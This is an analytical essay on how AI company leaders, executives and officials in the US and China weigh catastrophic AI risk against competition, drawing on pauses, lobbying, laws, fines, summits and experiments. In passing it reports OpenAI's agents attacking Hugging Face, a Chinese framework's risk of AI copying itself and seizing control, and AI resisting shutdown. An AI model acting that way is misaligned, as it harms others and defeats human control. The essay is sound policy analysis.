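OpenAI's sacrifices are harder to assess. Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of its top models in September came "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted by The Rupture Brief. That may well be true, but Siddiqui reports that the company was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers, so the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. Outsiders can't tell how much less, because neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's names anyone outside the company to check.

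Both pauses followed new evidence of danger, as they should if leaders weigh risks sensibly. OpenAI slowed down after its own agents attacked another company. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind as models began to speed up their own development. The attack also made lawsuits and regulation more likely, so a company that cared only about its own interests might have slowed down too.

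There are few earlier examples of restraint, but Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name, and the race started anyway. If Anthropic had gone first, it might have had the more famous product, so holding Claude back was probably the most expensive act of restraint by any of these companies.

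### Promises and lobbyists

Other evidence suggests that AI companies and their heads have not always acted on their stated concerns. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for every AI lab to pause training its most powerful models for six months. He registered xAI the same month. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power over four years to controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported the following May that the team responsible had never received close to that amount. The team broke up after its two leaders resigned.

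Companies have also made their safety promises conditional on what their competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more powerful models unless it could first show that its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Kaplan told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, since competitors were "blazing ahead".

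This is the same argument Altman made in his 2015 email, now made by a company whose founders had left his. It may be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". A commitment to stop matters most when rivals are going ahead, and Anthropic had just withdrawn its commitment to stop in that situation.

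The companies differ more over legislation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes. Musk supported it, and Anthropic eventually said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025. But in October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked, and safety campaigners objected that it would override state laws. In a post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated into Chinese, Amodei admitted that the provisions overriding state laws were too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill.

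Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses the industry of saying one thing in public and "paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores has a personal stake in the dispute, because a political fund called Leading the Future had campaigned against him. But the fund is also evidence for his complaint, since it started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and others, to oppose candidates who favoured strict state laws on AI. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group that supports regulation.

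A leader who would slow down if others did should want outsiders to check all the companies. Altman backed independent auditors in September. If OpenAI was resisting laws that would require such auditors at the same time, its lobbying is better evidence of what it would accept than his interview answers. OpenAI replies that it is preparing safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

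The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade the companies' safety practices. In both of its 2025 reports, no company scored above a D for planning to control AI that might threaten human existence. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. These grades are now a year or more old, and the institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Still, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence suggests that the experts were not unfair.

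### Executives in other industries

Heads of ordinary companies have also had to form a view of AI, usually without knowing much about it. At a Yale summit in June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a survey about AI. In it, 42% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and 8% said it could do so within five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried. CNN, which reported the poll, said the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola took part.

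This was an informal poll, taken at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and "could" covers anything from a near certainty to a remote possibility. Oddly, the answers had no middle ground. Hardly anyone who thinks in probabilities would say that AI can *never* destroy humanity, so many of these executives seem to have treated the risk as either real or nonexistent.

Companies' official documents suggest that few have acted on such fears. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including an annual report from each. They checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged and compared the results with the views of 272 experts.

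Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. The most common concern was discrimination, which 41% of the top 100 mentioned. The researchers found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. None of the top 100 mentioned the risk that competition would lead developers to release unsafe systems, although the experts considered it among the most serious.

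The top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each. Those that build general-purpose AI acknowledged far more, 8.1 on average, but the pattern was the same:

| Risk | General-purpose AI developers in the top 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 of 13 |
| AI acting against human goals | 2 of 13 |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0 of 13 |

These figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because the sample contained only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025. The sample does include Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The documents also predate the alarm of September 2026, so a repeat of the study might find more.

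Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may know about a risk and manage it without mentioning it in its reports. But American companies normally have a good reason to list anything that might go wrong, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. A board that mentions discrimination but not loss of control may think that discrimination could lead to a lawsuit and that extinction would leave no one to bring one.

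Compulsory reporting might change this. The same study cites research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. AI companies can't yet measure their chance of losing control of an AI the way they can measure emissions, but a similar rule would at least require them to say whether they had tried.

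## How officials weigh AI risk against national advantage

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and other company heads called for a slowdown under a rule that would bind every company at once, which only governments could impose. Officials don't collect the profits from AI, but they are responsible for their country's position against its rivals. Within two days of Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump had rejected the idea and China's Foreign Ministry had called the American debate "fear-mongering", though their reasons differed.

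### What American officials have said

The Trump administration set out its position in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, whose title begins *Winning the Race*. The plan describes a race for "global dominance" and contains more than 90 measures, many of them meant to remove regulations, build data centres faster and sell American AI abroad. It also includes research on understanding and controlling AI, and government tests of powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It does not discuss human extinction, and hardly any of its precautions would delay an American company.

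At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He sounded less sure in May, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

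Trump was more definite. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he told reporters on 13 September 2026 that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump said Amodei's essay "won't stop our progress" during a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive put on speaker for an audience.

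Vance and Trump made different arguments. Vance thought a pause would be dangerous if China didn't join it, so good evidence that China would stop ought to change his answer. Trump denied the danger of AI itself, and someone who is sure that the disasters won't happen has no reason to slow down even if China does.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made a third argument, that the companies are free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A day later he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He went on to suggest that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).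 When Amodei published his plan for a federal law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

Sacks's invitation to the companies to slow down is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry with China leaves no choice. An American slowdown would help China just as much whether the companies chose it or Congress imposed it. He seems to object mainly to government control over the companies, and fear of regulatory capture is a respectable reason for that. But competition between the American companies makes a voluntary slowdown unlikely, and liability does little to deter firms that couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

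Officials also had little domestic political reason to act on the warnings. According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington. By late October, people close to the White House and Congress were telling Axios that AI leaders had become a political liability (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

The administration has been a little more careful than Trump's remarks suggest. In early August it set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. The Times of Israel reports that the terms were still unclear in September, so it is hard to say whether the review could delay a release.

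### Caution and speed in Beijing

Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about losing control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that lists the risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of early warning and emergency response.

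In Ding's analogy, the driver wants good brakes in order to drive fast, and none of this was a call to slow down. In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The targets concern spreading AI through the economy, which is a different goal from being first to superintelligence, though the same companies and chips can serve both.

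So it was not a complete reversal when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected the American calls for a slowdown on 14 September 2026. According to Forlini, he said that fear-mongering would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". China trails the United States in advanced chips and would still trail if both countries slowed down by the same amount. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt to keep "a vanishing market lead". The weaker side in Roussel and colleagues' model also has reason to keep racing.

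Official statements are weak evidence of what Xi believes. When Chinese officials say AI must be "controllable", they may also mean that the Communist Party must control what AI tells people, or that China shouldn't depend on foreign suppliers. Still, the Chinese government has written that AI might seize power, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought Americans had made up the whole danger.

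### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments would hold talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A channel for dealing with AI incidents, and further talks in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | According to the American side, humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI |

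The May agreement was vague enough for the two sides to describe it differently. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Guo instead announced a dialogue between governments. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no matching statement. Officials finally discussed AI in September, days before Xi's visit.

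The Washington summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal agreement on AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that a planned incident mechanism would cover risks and benefits, and that experts valued it mainly as a way to stop disputes from getting worse. The White House said the two leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On regulation, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

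In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. That would be a step towards shared safety standards. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

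The evidence that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes largely from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC both leaders thought AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency's account, reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI "under human control", but doesn't mention an agreement on military AI. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

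An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would be hard to enforce, because a country could remove the humans without anyone abroad noticing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would comply, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. They think automation might appeal most to states losing ground, which would be under the greatest pressure to break the agreement.

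On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nothing the two governments announced in the autumn limited how fast either would develop AI, or let either inspect the other's laboratories. An incident channel is valuable because it might stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't help a government find out whether its rival would slow down.

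### The case for fearing a Chinese lead

The best argument for refusing to fall behind starts from the dominance doctrine's prediction that automated AI research will make any lead grow. Suppose one country is six months behind another, and AI capability, however one measures it, doubles every six months. The follower then has half the leader's capability. If capability starts doubling every month instead, a follower still six months behind will have one sixty-fourth.

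Amadori and colleagues write that such a lead might allow missile defences that cancel out a nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, or tightly coordinated drone swarms. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs and warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A country can't sensibly test the theory by waiting to see whether it is defeated, because the defeat might be permanent.

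China is also a serious competitor. Some Chinese companies, like their American rivals, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that this had become the company's primary objective. If the Chinese government took over such a project, foreigners might learn of it late.

The United States also could not easily check a Chinese promise to stop. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count, and that people often misjudge what it can do. Governments have broken such promises before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. An American president who trusted a Chinese pledge without inspections would also be taking a risk.

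This argument works even if the danger is unlikely, because people who take a 10% chance of extinction seriously can hardly dismiss a 10% chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship.

Some experts doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. These doubts are reasonable, but nobody has tested whether an AI far more capable than people could defeat a missile submarine. Officials can't rule out a decisive lead, just as they can't rule out losing control of AI.

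Rendall and colleagues add that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Their disbelief also makes them careless about losing control of their own superintelligence.

### Does rivalry leave no choice?

Concern about a Chinese lead is a good reason for the United States to stay ahead, but a weaker reason never to pause, because a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead. If American companies were six months ahead, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would use up between a third and a half of that lead, and they would still be in front.

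Amodei's wait would apply to each much stronger model, so two 90-day waits would use up the six-month lead. A leader can therefore pause only once or twice without its rival's help. After that, it needs an agreement, a bigger lead or a willingness to come second.

Bessent's estimate of China's progress suggests there may be more room for a pause. He said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips, and he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using online. Chips are only part of what makes a good model, so a lead of years in chips can shrink to months in models. But officials who think China is years behind in something so important should find it easier to consider a short pause, though Bessent didn't draw that conclusion.

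In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though not top-of-the-range chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that winning the AI race would decide everything would need a very good reason to sell its rival the means of catching up. Supporters argued that Chinese firms would keep depending on American technology instead of developing their own. According to AsiaOne, though, China ordered few H200s, and the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

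Restrictions on chips could make it safer for America to pause, because they slow China without speeding anyone up. Amodei supports both for that reason. But the restrictions also give Chinese officials their main evidence that American talk of safety is about staying ahead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi was unhappy with American attempts to contain Chinese AI and would follow "his own agenda". Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who thought Washington wanted talks only because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Some people on each side read the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness or a trick.

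Neither side has much evidence about what the other would do in a pause. Vance put his fear as a question. Bessent's evidence about cyberattacks shows that people misuse Chinese models, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would keep to an agreement. Chinese commentators can point to real chip controls, but a country that restricts chips might still be willing to slow down if it could verify that China was slowing down too. On 14 September each government publicly rejected a slowdown, giving the other a new reason to expect no cooperation.

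Those refusals may partly have been bargaining before a summit. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two countries hadn't agreed on basics such as which models to test. That sounds more like the start of a negotiation than proof that one is hopeless.

By early December 2026, neither government had announced offering the other a limit that both could check. Such an offer would be the obvious way to answer Vance's question, so the two governments may have a choice they haven't explored.

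### Officials in simulated AI crises

RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises called the Day After AGI, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. In one scenario, AI carries out a damaging cyberattack on the United States, and the players don't know at first who or what is behind it. A foreign government, a criminal group and a runaway AI would call for very different responses. A president might retaliate against China if it had ordered the attack, but would want China's help if an AI were spreading through both countries' computers.

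The scenario is useful because it shows that governments have procedures for attacks by other governments but hardly any for attacks that nobody ordered. It also gives the incident channel between Washington and Beijing an obvious purpose, provided that each side would believe the other when it said it was not behind an attack.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The organisers, who ran the games over four years, found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that players often reached international agreements that were then hard to keep. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

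The players came from varied backgrounds, so these results don't show how officials would choose. The results also rest on the impressions of the people who ran the games and designed their rules. If those rules make unchecked racing dangerous, the bad outcomes of racing may reflect the design. The players' repeated attempts to make agreements are still of some interest, because the players made their own decisions and the rules didn't require agreements.

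Even 43 games are too few to estimate how likely an outcome is. If every game were a perfect copy of the real world and none had ended in a particular disaster, the chance of that disaster could still be as high as 7%. Games are better for finding out which options people overlook than for predicting what they will do. An invented scenario can still teach a minister a real fact, such as that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre.

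### Asking officials directly

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that many expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight. Support was stronger among Democrats, but it grew to a majority among Republicans between the two surveys.

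That change is hard to attribute to any one cause, since ChatGPT was only part of what happened that year. But it suggests that officials' views on AI are less settled than their views on issues like taxes. Local officials aren't responsible for competing with China, however, so their support for oversight doesn't show how they would vote if a national security adviser warned that oversight would end America's lead.

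Surveys of civil servants tend to cover their use of AI at work. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Jonathan Bright, Florence Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 British public service professionals in areas such as health, education and social work. Of these, 22% used a generative AI system and 45% knew of its use in their field. Respondents were mostly positive about the technology, but people who find it useful at work may still worry about superintelligence. Neither this survey nor the American one included a question about how much risk of catastrophe would be worth taking for a national advantage.

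Legislators have revealed a little more through what they sign and how they vote. In December 2025 the non-profit ControlAI announced that more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed on to its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. They chose to sign, so their views may differ from their colleagues', and they gave up little by signing.

A US Senate vote is better evidence. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Its supporters had argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Many senators cared about other things, such as child safety and states' rights, but nearly all were willing to reject an argument about rivalry with China when it conflicted with something they wanted to protect.

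### What the laws charge

The penalties in AI laws are another indication of how seriously officials take the risk of catastrophe, because legislators have to set an amount. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those that pose a "systemic risk".

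The largest fines look like this for a company with revenue of $13 billion, about what OpenAI earned in 2025, and for one with $400 billion, about what Alphabet earned:

| Law | Largest fine | As a share of $13 billion | As a share of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | 0.00025% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.008%, then 0.02% | 0.00025%, then 0.00075% |
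| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | 3% |

A company that earns $13 billion a year makes $1 million in about 40 minutes. Alphabet makes it in 80 seconds. Suppose the smaller company could save $20 million by skipping a required precaution and had an even chance of being caught. In California, its expected fine would be half of $1 million, or $500,000, so it would come out ahead by breaking the rule. Under the European maximum, the expected fine would be $195 million, far more than the company would save.

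SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. At the $10 million per life that Jones used, 50 lives are worth $500 million, or 500 times the largest fine of $1 million. But the fine is for breaking rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, and victims could still sue for the harm. A company that published a false safety plan might also face angry investors and bad publicity, which would probably hurt it more than the fine.

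The American penalties shrank as the bills came closer to becoming law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have allowed fines for a first serious violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion.

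Rivalry may explain this, since states compete for AI companies much as countries do, and a governor whose state loses them can suffer politically. The sponsors may also have accepted small fines to get the reporting rules passed. A state that receives early reports of accidents can decide later whether it needs stronger penalties, so the compromise is reasonable if the first accidents are small.

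The European law is stricter, and since August 2026 it has let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models and restrict access to the European market. But its highest fines, up to 7% of a company's turnover, are for using AI for a banned purpose, such as social scoring of citizens. The maximum fine for failing to manage the risk of losing control of a powerful model is less than half that.

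European regulators also seldom use their full powers. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue the year before. At that rate, a fine on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been about $140 million, which is still 140 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

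## Whether framing, warnings and near misses change decisions

A clearer warning can change the decision of a leader who has misjudged a danger, but it should have little effect on one who understands the danger and goes ahead because they would lose too much by stopping. Researchers can test the effect of presentation by describing the same danger to officials in different ways, or by telling some of them about an earlier near miss. Officials in an experiment have no rival or election to worry about, though, so even if presentation changes their choices, it might not outweigh real incentives.

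### Numbers instead of words

American intelligence agencies usually describe uncertainty with words such as "likely" or "remote". Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. As Friedman recounts, their written report to President Kennedy described the plan only as having "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

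Many officials still avoid numbers because they fear false precision. A minister who reads "65%" may assume that somebody has measured it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, reasoned that if this fear is justified, numbers should make officials more eager to act, strengthen whatever view the odds already suggest, or make them less willing to wait for more information.

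Researchers gave 208 officials at the US National War College, mostly military officers, three hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the odds as phrases and others as percentages. All rated their support for acting, and for waiting, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the middle version of the hostage rescue, in which the odds were neither very good nor very bad. For comparison, 1,458 members of the public took the full test online.

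In the middle version, there was a 65% chance that three American hostages were at a compound in Syria. If they were, special forces had an 80% chance of getting them out alive. There was a 50% chance that soldiers would be wounded or killed. The other half of the sample read "likely", "very likely" and "an even chance" instead of the percentages.

| | Hostage rescue, middle version | All scenarios |
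|---|---|---|
| War College officials | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| Air University officials | −0.81 | Not tested |
| Members of the public | −0.98 | −0.45 |

*Change in support for acting, in points on the seven-point scale, when percentages replaced phrases*

Numerical odds made both groups of officials less willing to launch the rescue, the opposite of what the sceptics feared. Across all the scenarios, the War College officials' support hardly changed, and the difference of −0.10 could easily be due to chance. The hostage result was the only clear one among nine combinations of scenario and odds. It might also have been chance, but the result was then nearly the same among the Air University officials. Their support for waiting also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11. The other groups shifted in the same direction, but by less.

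Friedman and colleagues do not establish why this happened. Numbers may have helped people see the odds of the whole mission. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of then saving them give a 52% chance of success, whereas "likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging and cannot be multiplied. If so, the numbers helped people correct a misjudgement. But officials may instead dislike acting on numbers, which would itself be a bias. The verbal and numerical versions also differ slightly in content, because each phrase covers a range of about 14 percentage points.

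Extra caution isn't always safer. TEPCO's executives asked for more information about the tsunami risk when they should have built defences. All three scenarios in the experiment involved military action or aid, so we don't know whether numbers would also make officials slower to pay for protection.

The worry about false precision has more support when officials make the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the War College officials judged 35 statements about foreign affairs, using either percentages or phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse, because they chose extreme answers more often. Other ways of converting phrases into numbers shrank the gap to 6–11%, and there was no clear gap among officials who were more accurate than average. An agency could therefore give ministers numbers but should be careful about which analysts supply them.

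### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not, such as the shuttle flights before *Challenger* that returned safely with damaged seals. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Both groups rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed much lower. Superiors who judge managers this way reward dangerous shortcuts that happen to work.

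Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen described a related experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants drove a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to continue through a sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the rest.

Some of that could be good reasoning. A rover with a 40% chance of failure in each storm would survive three in a row only 22% of the time, so surviving three would be a reason to doubt the 40% estimate. But Dillon and Tinsley conclude that people who learn of near misses feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If AI leaders react the same way, one who has put the risk at 10% for years might keep giving that figure while worrying less after each release that goes well.

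Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane.

Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost did. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill says she thinks the interpretation changes how bad the danger seems rather than how likely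 it seems. She also cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, in which needless evacuations for the first had only a minor effect on people's decisions about the second.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could support either interpretation. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he treated the attack as a disaster that almost happened, but a sceptic could point out that no catastrophe followed.

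Airlines seem to learn from some near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of data from 1990 to 2007, in which airlines improved after near misses of a recognised type that had already caused accidents, but learned less from other types. This is discouraging for efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction by definition has no earlier cases.

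### How to describe the danger from AI

Most experiments on how to present AI risk have used members of the public. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from present harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

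But concern about extinction doesn't seem to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and extinction came last for willingness to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Campaigners want messages that recruit supporters, so these tests are weak evidence of what would persuade a minister who can act alone.

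A warning may do better when it starts with familiar problems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. Both conservatives and liberals liked a story that began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups can show that people like a message, but not that it would change their votes.

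How people think about rivalry with China also depends on what they read. In an early survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different arguments about an AI arms race. Those who read about its dangers supported cooperation with China more than investment in military AI. The others tended to support both about equally, as if the two didn't conflict. Polls suggest that many voters would accept the trade-off once it's spelled out. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

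Warnings could also backfire. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This is only a correlation, but one possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful fear facing an enemy that has it. A government that believed an extinction warning might likewise race harder.

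The few experiments on officials don't settle whether framing changes their decisions. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes sending emails about AI to the offices of US state legislators. Stories were as effective as expert information at getting the offices to follow a link or sign up for a webinar. These responses measure attention rather than policy decisions, and they may have come from aides rather than legislators.

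*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports how 117 British members of Parliament judged nuclear threats in October 2024, in an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Like the British public in two earlier experiments, they tended to find a threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out. Automation makes a threat credible partly because nobody can call it off, which also makes it more dangerous. Warning a leader that such a system might start a war by itself could therefore make the system more attractive.

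Better information might matter more inside AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This pattern could be because ignorance leads to complacency, or because people who think the danger is nonsense have little reason to read about it.

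### Reagan in 1983

On 10 October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". That autumn, his defence secretary and his most senior general briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience".

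In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the steps for launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. In 1990, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" without realising it. Some historians, such as Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

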